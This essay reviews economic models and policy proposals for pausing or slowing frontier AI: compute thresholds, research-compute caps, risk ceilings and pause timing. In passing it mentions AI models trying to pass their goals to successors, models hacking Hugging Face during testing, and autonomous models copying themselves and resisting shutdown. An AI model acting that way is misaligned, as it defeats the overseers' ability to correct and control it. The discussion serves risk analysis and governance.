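In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones modeled how long to run an AI rather than how long to delay it. The AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the best stopping time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth a tenth of a year's consumption but brings an expected loss of 1% of the value of life. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

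If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, it takes 40 years to reach that point, and the total risk of extinction along the way is about 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is about 4%. In the second case, people soon gain most of the well-being that money can provide, so they would rather protect their lives than get richer.

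Jones found that a planner would accept far more risk if AI also reduced mortality. AI would then add years of life as well as consumption, and years of life keep their value as people get richer. Much of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on the medical benefits.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom for counting only people alive today. He finds this striking because much of Bostrom's earlier work is about the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. He accepts that Bostrom is open about the limitation, but thinks this lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion while denying that he recommends it.

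Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online exchange with critics, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could form part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so his assumption is closer to their usual practice than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. That is a fair description of public spending, but it doesn't show that voters are indifferent to human extinction, which the model depends on.

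A related objection is that many living people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, even if they would gain no extra years from it themselves. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and expects it to roughly cancel out, since a grandparent might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might want an earlier one for the grandparent's. But as Haggstrom points out, this leaves out living people's concern for future generations who don't yet exist. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

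Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though requiring everyone to agree would be too much. Changing a number in the model cannot answer this objection, because even if the gamble were good for the average person, it would not follow that a company may take it on everyone's behalf. The comparison with surgery is weak here because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission.

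Other critics question the 1,400 years. The exact figure has a limited effect, since raising it to a million years shortens the wait at $r=0.1$ only from 9.5 years to 9.2. A much smaller gain does change the wait a lot, as the row for 20 extra years shows. The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. Bostrom notes that his risk of doom can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone like the certain death of 97% of people. Many people who would consider the first would refuse to consider the second. Because the model treats death as the worst outcome, it leaves out futures in which people survive under permanent oppression.

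Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. If the death rate fell by 90% from the start, the wait at $r=0.1$ would rise from 9.5 years to about 34. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-aging treatments could justify a much later launch, and he calculates some cases in which mortality falls before launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so his shorter waits are too short for readers who expect rapid medical progress.

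### The number nobody has measured

The result depends most on $r$, the rate at which waiting reduces the launch risk. Safety researchers have not measured $r$. They also disagree about the starting risk, but knowing it exactly would not settle how long to wait. At a starting risk of 50%, the basic model gives no delay for one value of $r$ and almost ten years for another.

The rule can be turned around to find how quickly research would have to reduce the risk for further waiting to pay.

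| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% of the current risk |
| 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 91% |

When the launch risk is lower, research has to remove a larger share of it each year to justify waiting, because the same share is a smaller reduction in risk while the yearly death rate stays the same. These figures use Bostrom's basic assumptions. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait even if research reduced the risk much more slowly. If the only aim is survival, as it is for Binder, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting at a launch risk of 10% is worthwhile if research removes about 1% of that risk each year.

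The rate also depends on the restriction, including whether it lets researchers keep studying the most capable models. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly. His expectation is a judgement that no experiment has tested.

Economists who ask how much to spend on AI safety also don't know how much risk the money would remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Spending 5% could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades and the money removes enough risk.

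Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI showed how much its work during the pauses of 2026 had lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that chance were 10% and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks postponed the launch of superintelligence by six weeks. Anthropic would have to reduce the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point to justify the delay in Bostrom's basic model, and no existing safety test can detect a change that small.

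## How strict should a limit be?

A government that decides to slow AI down has to choose a numerical limit. Most existing rules are based on training compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, one of the Biden administration's last rules, used a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP to determine which models it controlled. Other proposals would limit how much compute goes to research, how close anyone may come to a dangerous system, or the estimated risk.

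### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

Suppose a law bans all training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so the ban permits more capable models every year. After two years, a run at $10^{25}$ FLOP could match one that originally took $9\times10^{25}$ FLOP if training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or $3.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP if it improves 6-fold. A model that needs ten times the permitted compute when the ban begins would become legal to train after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

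The ban could keep up only if its threshold fell each year to a third or a sixth of the previous year's level. After three years it would be $3.7\times10^{23}$ or $4.6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, low enough to cover many developers who are far from the frontier. Inspectors would also have more trouble finding violations, since smaller runs need fewer chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, accept that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. They suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, and note that the European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. They would give models a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model matched the previous best performance with less compute. They would not let the tests trigger a pause, because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. They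 also want a large safety margin, since such tests are still imprecise.

Thresholds that trigger duties instead of a ban have a different problem. Companies use more compute each year, so more and more models cross the threshold, including some that are by then quite ordinary. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross various thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

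| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above $10^{27}$ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

These are forecasts from April 2025, when about 30 public models had passed $10^{25}$ FLOP and two had passed $10^{26}$. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database lists only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low, but the EU's rules don't cover every model, so the number with legal duties could be smaller.

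The last row of the table shows a threshold that moves with the frontier. In the median forecast, it covers about 15 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff. It helps a government decide whom to monitor, but it cannot limit capability because it rises whenever someone trains a larger model. A ban needs an absolute threshold that is lowered over time.

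### Limits based on breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers another way to set a limit. Its negotiators aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, to at least one year so that other countries could notice a violation and respond. For AI, breakout time would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from the most capable permitted models to dangerous ones, such as systems that could take control from people or help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

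A limit based on breakout time has to be set well below the level that is dangerous. A government might believe a model is safe and still forbid it, because a violator could use it to build a dangerous successor within weeks. This problem is worse for AI than for uranium, because a better model helps researchers build the next one, while a country's stock of uranium doesn't help its engineers enrich more. Progress in AI therefore speeds up as a violator gets closer to a dangerous model.

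Some supporters of a pause want a planned breakout time of two to three years, which is longer than they think governments need to act, because they expect the estimate to be badly wrong. A three-year plan that turns out to give one year is much safer than a one-year plan that gives four months. Those who also think full automation of AI research is only a year or two away conclude that governments would have to order companies to destroy the weights of some existing models. Even that would set violators back only to the level of the best model whose weights anyone can download.

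Breakout time is a good way to think about the margin a limit needs, but it is hard to turn into law. Nuclear inspectors can calculate how long a bomb would take by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium, but no such calculation exists for AI. Breakout time also shortens when someone publishes a better training method or buys more chips, so the authority would need the power to tighten the limit at short notice.

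### How much a partial cut slows research

Most restrictions would slow research rather than stop it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a simple rule for how much:

$$\text{speed}=\text{research productivity}\times(\text{research share}\times\text{compute})^{\varepsilon}.$$

Research productivity is how much a lab achieves with a given amount of compute, and it rises as the lab's own models get better at research. The exponent $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly speed responds to compute. At $\varepsilon=1/2$, four times the compute doubles the speed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose this value for illustration, and a different one would greatly change the effect of a restriction. The table shows the speed that remains when the research share is cut from 50%.

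| New research share | $\varepsilon=1/4$ | $\varepsilon=1/2$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 5% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

At $\varepsilon=1/2$, a company that loses 90% of its research compute keeps 32% of its speed. A government that wants a large slowdown therefore has to cut research compute by much more than one might expect. If progress depends mostly on ideas that need little compute, even a 99% cut leaves a third of the speed.

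A limit on the share of compute used for research weakens as total compute grows. If the government cuts that share from 50% to 5% and total compute doubles every six months, research compute returns to its old level in about 20 months. To keep research compute flat, the government would have to halve the permitted share every six months or cap the amount of research compute instead.

Gan applies the rule to a period that the AI Futures Project expects to be especially dangerous. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In his scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a research share of 50%. His formula gives 33 months if the share is cut to 5%. If compute did not grow, the period would last about 32 months at the 50% share and 100 months at the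 5% share, so growth in compute removes most of the delay that the cut would otherwise cause.

The same rule gives a rough breakout time. Suppose the leading company could reach a dangerous system in three months without adding compute. A violator with the same methods and models but a hundredth of the research compute would need about 30 months at $\varepsilon=1/2$, and between nine and ten at $\varepsilon=1/4$. Only the 30-month estimate would satisfy supporters of a two-year margin, and nobody has established which exponent is closer to the truth.

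### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States, roughly in order of how much preparation they need.

A full pause on making frontier models more capable could start almost at once. The government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. It also expects the pause to be imperfect, because companies could generate training data beforehand to use afterward, and human researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

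Compute floors would let some research continue. The third option would replace them with a nine-month lag on the models used in research. The group's example split is 70% for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capability research, and the group would adjust it as capability tests showed how fast models were improving. The group would also forbid companies to train on their customers' data, because a company could otherwise have a friendly customer generate training material and count that work as serving customers.

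A company could get around the safety floor by calling almost any research safety research. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used the reserved compute for capability research would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less informative about real models. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, which it would accept losing to capability research, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

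The group assumes that safety research would still advance capability about as much as another 5% of compute. In Gan's formula, a 10% research share then extends the 18 months to 28, or to 33 if safety research didn't advance capability. The floors would therefore delay the end of the period by 10 to 15 months, compared with the year the group thinks China would need to catch up.

The fourth option is the risk ceiling, which the group considers best if governments can carry it out well. In the group's example, AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if companies go through the 18-month period at full speed. The group guesses that a ceiling could lower this to about 40% without letting China overtake. Spread across three companies and 18 months, that 40% averages roughly 1% per company per month.

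A ceiling of 1% would not by itself keep the total chance of catastrophe to 40%. If all three companies operated at the ceiling for 30 months (the original 18 plus a year of delay), the total would be about 60%. The ceiling might also be higher than the average, since the group would allow more risk in the most dangerous months. The group admits that even 1% is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy one aircraft.

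### Why the group prefers a risk ceiling

The group's main argument is about when the extra time comes. A fixed research share slows companies most while their models are fairly weak. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes would do more harm and the models are good enough to help with safety research.

Gan's scenario supports this. Cutting the research share to 5% lengthens the first half of the rise in his capability index from 15 months to 29, and the second half from three months to four. So 14 of the 15 extra months come in the first half, while three-quarters of the danger is in the second. These proportions follow from his assumption that AI speeds up research as it improves. If AI speeds up research less than he assumes, a fixed share spreads the delay more evenly.

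A risk ceiling would also reward precautions other than going slowly. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the useful response is to withdraw that model until the problem is fixed. Doing so gains the company nothing legally under a compute floor, but lowers its assessed risk under a ceiling. Closer monitoring and designs that are less efficient but easier to understand also lower that risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster.

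All of this depends on being able to measure the risk. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several outside assessors, but it notes that all the existing assessments are lacking in some way. One by METR, for instance, contains no numerical estimates of risk. Unlike aviation engineers, who can draw on a long record of failures, assessors have no past AI takeovers to study, and they would have to predict the effects of models that don't exist yet. They would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover, which is hard because early signs are vague and a late sign, such as a billion deaths, comes after governments have lost the power to act.

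The group also expects companies to press the assessors for low risk estimates. A government could instead find that a company it dislikes is too risky, and nobody could prove the finding was biased. A monthly limit may also lead companies to neglect research that pays off only in the long run, because they can meet the limit by adding guards and monitors without knowing how to control much stronger models.

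The preference for a ceiling therefore depends on how accurate the assessors' estimates are. If they can be wrong by a factor of ten, a limit of 1% a month might in practice allow 10% or demand 0.1%. A compute floor is much cruder, but it is clear whether a company meets it. The group's advice to begin with the simple limits and work towards the ceiling therefore makes sense, provided the simple limits can last until the assessors are ready.

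### Which uncertainty each limit leaves open

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in his 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. A government that wants less of a harmful activity can cap it or tax it. If the government has full information, both can produce the same result. The choice matters when the government doesn't know how much the activity is worth to the companies doing it.

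If a government caps research compute, it knows how much companies will use, but not how much valuable work they will have to give up. If it taxes research compute instead, it knows how much it adds to the price of each unit, but not how many units companies will still buy. If research turns out to be worth more than expected, a cap will be too strict and a tax too weak.

Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the harm from one more unit of compute rises as companies use more ($b$) and how fast the value of one more unit falls ($c$). In Weitzman's simplest case, where both change at constant rates, the expected loss from a tax is $(b/c)^2$ times the expected loss from a cap. The expected loss from a tax is therefore nine times as large as that from a cap if harm rises three times as steeply as value falls, and one-ninth as large if value falls three times as steeply as harm rises.

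The Substack writer felipecalerof draws the same distinction for AI in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* He thinks caps are better suited to catastrophic risks, where a small increase in capability might lead to disaster, and taxes to harms that grow smoothly. He recommends a yearly cap on each company's research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on the largest training runs, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one run. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

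He also points out that a tax weakens as AI becomes more valuable. If a tax triples the price of research compute and the value of the research later triples too, companies will want as much compute as they did before the tax. He counts this partly as an advantage, since it relieves some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed cap. But a government that needs a dependable slowdown would have to keep raising the tax without knowing how companies will respond.

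Weitzman's result helps less with the largest uncertainty in AI, which is how much harm it could do. People disagree about this most. He showed that uncertainty about the harm doesn't change the choice between a cap and a tax, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about the value, because it affects both equally. A risk ceiling is meant to address uncertainty about the harm directly by tightening when assessors think the danger has grown.

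Gan extends Weitzman's contrast to risk ceilings. A ceiling fixes the monthly risk and lets the delay vary, so companies have to wait longer if safety research goes badly. In his model, compute floors instead fix the dates at which each level of capability arrives and let the risk vary.

| Limit | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | The compute that goes to research | The cost to companies, and how capable and risky their models become |
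| Tax on research compute | The extra price of each unit | How much research companies still do |
| Compute floors | How companies divide their compute | How much risk remains |
| Risk ceiling | The assessed risk per month | How long progress takes |

A government could accept an open-ended delay if no rival were close. If its lead were about a year, it might have to abandon the ceiling on risk just when safety research was proving difficult, so it would want to promise both that the risk will stay below the ceiling and that the delay will not outlast the lead.

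### A risk ceiling with a 12-month deadline

Gan asks when a government can keep both promises. In his model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and at full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which protects every later model. The monthly risk is

$$\lambda=(h+kv)\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is the state risk of running the current model, $k$ is the step risk for each unit of capability gained, and $v$ is how fast capability rises. The risk halves each time $S$ grows by about 0.69.

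His ceiling is about 5% a month for the three leading companies together, or 1.6% each. Under his deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline applies at every stage because a rival could overtake at any of them. Companies therefore have at most 30 months to finish what would take 18 at full speed.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times ($\log_2 57\approx5.8$). In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if companies put all their compute into safety research, so reducing the risk to the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months before rounding.

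At the assumed safety productivity, the work would take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30-month deadline. At half that productivity, it would take over 34 months. The break-even point is 57% of the assumed value ($17.2/30$). If productivity might be lower than that, a government cannot promise both this ceiling and this deadline, whatever rule it writes. The real break-even point is higher than 57%, because this calculation leaves no compute for building the models.

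Gan then looks for a plan that would actually work, and calls it "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, companies stop capability research and put all their compute into safety. Then they repeat the development path they would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late. Their compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so this takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% can go to safety research. (Whether a pause should come first or later is a separate question, which Gan also studies.)

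The plan meets both promises if safety productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, his results don't show whether a workable plan exists. Most of the gap comes from step risk, the risk that each new step adds. The 57% figure includes only the risk of running the final model, but a company still advancing at full pace also carries step risk, which in this scenario doubles the total risk and requires halving it once more.

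At the full assumed productivity, the plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If productivity is only 69% of that level, the chance under the plan rises to 8%.

Under this restriction, customers get no AI services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of services over five years. The share is that low because he expects services after the restriction to be worth far more than any available before it. Measured over two years, the loss is 100%. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed value, a milder version would be enough. Companies would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would lose about 4% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

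The model leaves out a financial problem with the plan. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months under any rule. Companies with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth, and without it the second phase would take half of their compute, as it does at full speed. The milder version is more believable financially, but its companies also go without customers for more than seven months.

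### What the numbers rest on

Gan acknowledges that his inputs are assumed judgements rather than estimates from data. The 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the year of delay all come from the AI Futures Project's example. To derive safety productivity, he treats the group's guess that a ceiling would cut the risk from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause in which compute does not grow. He then calculates that safety research would have to reduce the danger by 8.3% a month to produce that effect. The 8% chance of catastrophe therefore rests on other people's guesses and is not independent evidence that the plan would work.

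Gan also chose the ceiling so that a company slowing down just enough to obey it would use exactly 12 months at the assumed safety productivity. If the full-speed risk were lower, he would lower the ceiling in proportion, so the 57% and 69% would stay the same. The result would be different for a government whose ceiling was already written into law. With a 10% risk at full speed, the same safety productivity and the original ceiling, the final model would be about four times too dangerous instead of 57 times, and about six months of full-time safety research would close the gap.

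Changing the length of the period matters less. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the two percentages fall to 50% and 59%, but learn-then-replay gives up 43% of five-year services. The plan depends far more on whether early safety research still works on later models. If half of the knowledge is lost, the plan needs 107% of the assumed productivity, so it fails if productivity is only as high as assumed.

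How companies obey a ceiling can matter as much as the ceiling itself. Gan simulates a simple response in which a company does nothing until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay under it. If safety work is a quarter as productive as assumed, the company falls 52 months behind. It runs dangerous models during those months, so state risk keeps adding up, and the total chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than the 75% at full speed. Compute floors, which put money and chips into safety research from the start, lower the chance by 15 points in the same case.

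That comparison holds the full-speed risk at 75% even though safety research is weaker. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling looks better. At half the assumed productivity, for instance, the ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 93.5% to 88.1%, but causes a delay of almost 33 months. Under either assumption, a company that waits for the ceiling to bind before it does more safety research misses the 12-month deadline by a wide margin.

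## When should a restriction start?

Suppose a country's lead over its rivals lets its AI companies delay for about a year. They could use that year now, while models are still fairly weak, or save it for when models become dangerous. The choice depends on how much more researchers can learn about safety from stronger models, and on whether governments will recognise the right moment and still be able to act.

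### The case for waiting

Safety researchers can only study models that exist, and Bostrom builds one version of his timing model on this constraint. Phase 1 is the time before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he defines loosely. He assumes moderate progress in this phase because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over.

Phase 2 begins when an AGI system is ready to launch. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year, return to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years as the easier problems run out, and finally become very slow.

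An example with invented rates shows how this affects the timing. Suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system is ready. Research then halves the risk in three months, halves it again over the next year, and after that cuts what remains by only 5% a year. By Bostrom's basic rule for people now alive, the developer should wait 15 months and launch at a risk of 5%. Five extra years in Phase 1, with research cutting the risk by 5% a year, would only have lowered it from 20% to about 15.5%.

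With Bostrom's own rates, the best pause in Phase 2 usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also change the length of Phase 1, shortening it is often best because the productive period then starts sooner.

He also considers a version in which the end of the pause depends on test results. The developer runs a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A system with a 10% risk passes a test 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a few tests barely distinguish them. The tests do identify very dangerous systems, and the developer then waits longer.

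Another reason to wait is that a developer can use its lead only once. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a company that uses four months of a six-month lead today has two left for the dangerous period. An early pause that seems pointless could also make people less willing to accept a later one.

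The plan relies on somebody noticing that Phase 2 has begun and having the power to stop there. It also treats AI as dangerous mainly at launch, but OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were still being tested. If systems are already dangerous inside the company, hurrying towards the most productive time for research also brings that danger sooner.

### When a later pause works better

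Gan calculates when it is better to delay a pause than to start it early. In his scenario, the takeoff is the 18 months after the Automated Coder arrives, and going through it at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company pauses capability research for 12 months, moves that compute into safety research, and then follows its original path a year late. Gan varies how productive safety research becomes by the end of the takeoff and how much of the safety knowledge gained early still applies to the final model.

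| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still works | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Chance of catastrophe, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

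In Gan's analysis, research becoming more productive later is not enough to justify delaying a restriction, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Delay makes a noticeable difference only if much of the early knowledge also stops working, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. Bostrom expects a much sharper burst of progress once the final system exists, which would favour a later pause. Danger that continues after the takeoff, which Gan's main scenario leaves out, would also favour a later pause.

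A pause can raise the total risk if it starts too late. In a simpler calculation that leaves out the benefit of growing compute, this happens after month 15.9 for a pause with the usual amount of safety research. By then the current model is so dangerous that using it for longer does more harm than the research can prevent.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan finds that a pause can lower the risk even if no useful research is done during it. The current model stays in use for longer, which adds risk, but compute keeps growing in the meantime. After a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, the company has four times as much compute. It then finishes in about 11 months what would have taken 18, and spends less time at each of the dangerous levels. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

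The benefit of moving faster after a pause is about the same whenever the pause begins. The danger during the pause depends on the model the company already has, so it grows with every month of progress before the pause. The benefit outweighs the danger only if the pause begins before month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk.

This result holds only if compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause and the company puts the usual half of it into capability research afterwards. Without that growth, a pause in which nobody learns anything always adds risk. State risk also has to be much lower for early models than for late ones. If it were the same for all models, the pause would raise total risk whenever it began.

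Gan also assumes that the step risk of moving to a new level doesn't depend on how fast the company gets there. Critics of pauses worry about an overhang because they expect sudden progress to be more dangerous. If they are right, the fast catch-up could cancel the benefit of pausing. The company still falls 12 months behind at the level where it stopped, even though it finishes the whole takeoff only about five months late. Month 12.8 therefore applies to only one scenario and cannot serve as a date for policy.

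### The Automated Coder as a trigger

The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder, the point at which AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is very uncertain.

They disagree about whether to start strong pacing now, partly because of these forecasts. Some think it would clearly do more good than harm on average, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all want to try moderate pacing immediately so that companies and auditors can practise. They particularly recommend a trial in which companies must use 5–20% of their compute for published safety research.

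One reason to start early is that a restriction planned for later may never be imposed. The government could change its mind, or companies could develop something more dangerous while people are still arguing about whether the Automated Coder has arrived. An early start would also set a precedent. But it would add much more time before the Automated Coder than after it, which is a poor use of the delay if most of the danger comes late.

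The effect of an early start on the American lead is less clear. The lead could shrink, leaving less room to slow down later, or it could grow if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

In August 2026, the American think tank IFP proposed that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level they do so. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move people and compute from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. People who doubt that AI will ever automate its own development could accept such a rule, because they would expect it never to take effect. IFP also warns that governments without a plan may respond to a crisis with much blunter measures, such as a ban on data centres.

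### How close is the trigger?

METR published the most direct outside evidence on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

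One basis for this estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

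The index may exaggerate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It gave very little weight to an informal poll in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

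Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

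Earlier evidence was mixed. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks still showed no recent acceleration in August.

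Part of the difference comes from models that Anthropic has not released. An Anthropic document for one of its public models put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself) makes the same point. Someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump. A restriction triggered by public benchmarks could therefore start late.

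A trigger set at full automation of research has a similar weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's finding suggests that a trigger needs a larger margin, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the Automated Coder. If a government takes six months to put a restriction into effect, companies moving at twice their old pace will make what used to be a year's progress in that time. The trigger has to be that far below the level the government wants to prevent.

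### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold, with large groups of chips kept in monitored data centres. People could still use existing models. He describes 15 developments that would make such a ban harder or impossible.

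Waiting could make a restriction on chips harder to enforce in three ways. Smuggling, wide sales and secret stockpiles could leave governments unable to find existing chips, and even a small share of the world's chips might be enough for one large training run. If chip production spread beyond today's few factories, new chips would be hard to track too. Developers might also learn to deceive the systems that monitor chips. Countries that stopped trusting those systems might have to switch the chips off, which would mean losing the use of existing models as well.

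The compute threshold could fail in four ways. Developers might spread a training run across many small clusters, each smaller than those inspectors monitor. Better algorithms could bring dangerous models below the threshold, and estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A new kind of AI could make training compute a poor guide to danger, as could models that gain much more from extra inference. Governments would probably have to restrict some research to prevent this, but those restrictions could fail if researchers moved abroad, states ran secret programmes or AI did the research.

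Three more developments involve dangerous models. First, training one is already a problem, because a model that needed 10,000 chips or more to train may run on just a few, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Second, if the weights are released or stolen, people can run the model on computers that no inspector monitors. Third, an autonomous model might copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could help build a catastrophic successor, so an AI that automates AI research would qualify.

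The remaining five are political. People and businesses may come to depend on AI and oppose restrictions, although job losses or misuse could turn them against AI. AI companies may gain more influence and lobby harder. Countries may refuse inspections, especially of military sites, or be unwilling to punish violations. A restriction would be harder to negotiate if more countries reached the frontier, and much harder if the United States and China went to war.

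| How hard to reverse, according to Barnett | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and more inference; training a dangerous model; releasing it; releasing an autonomous model |
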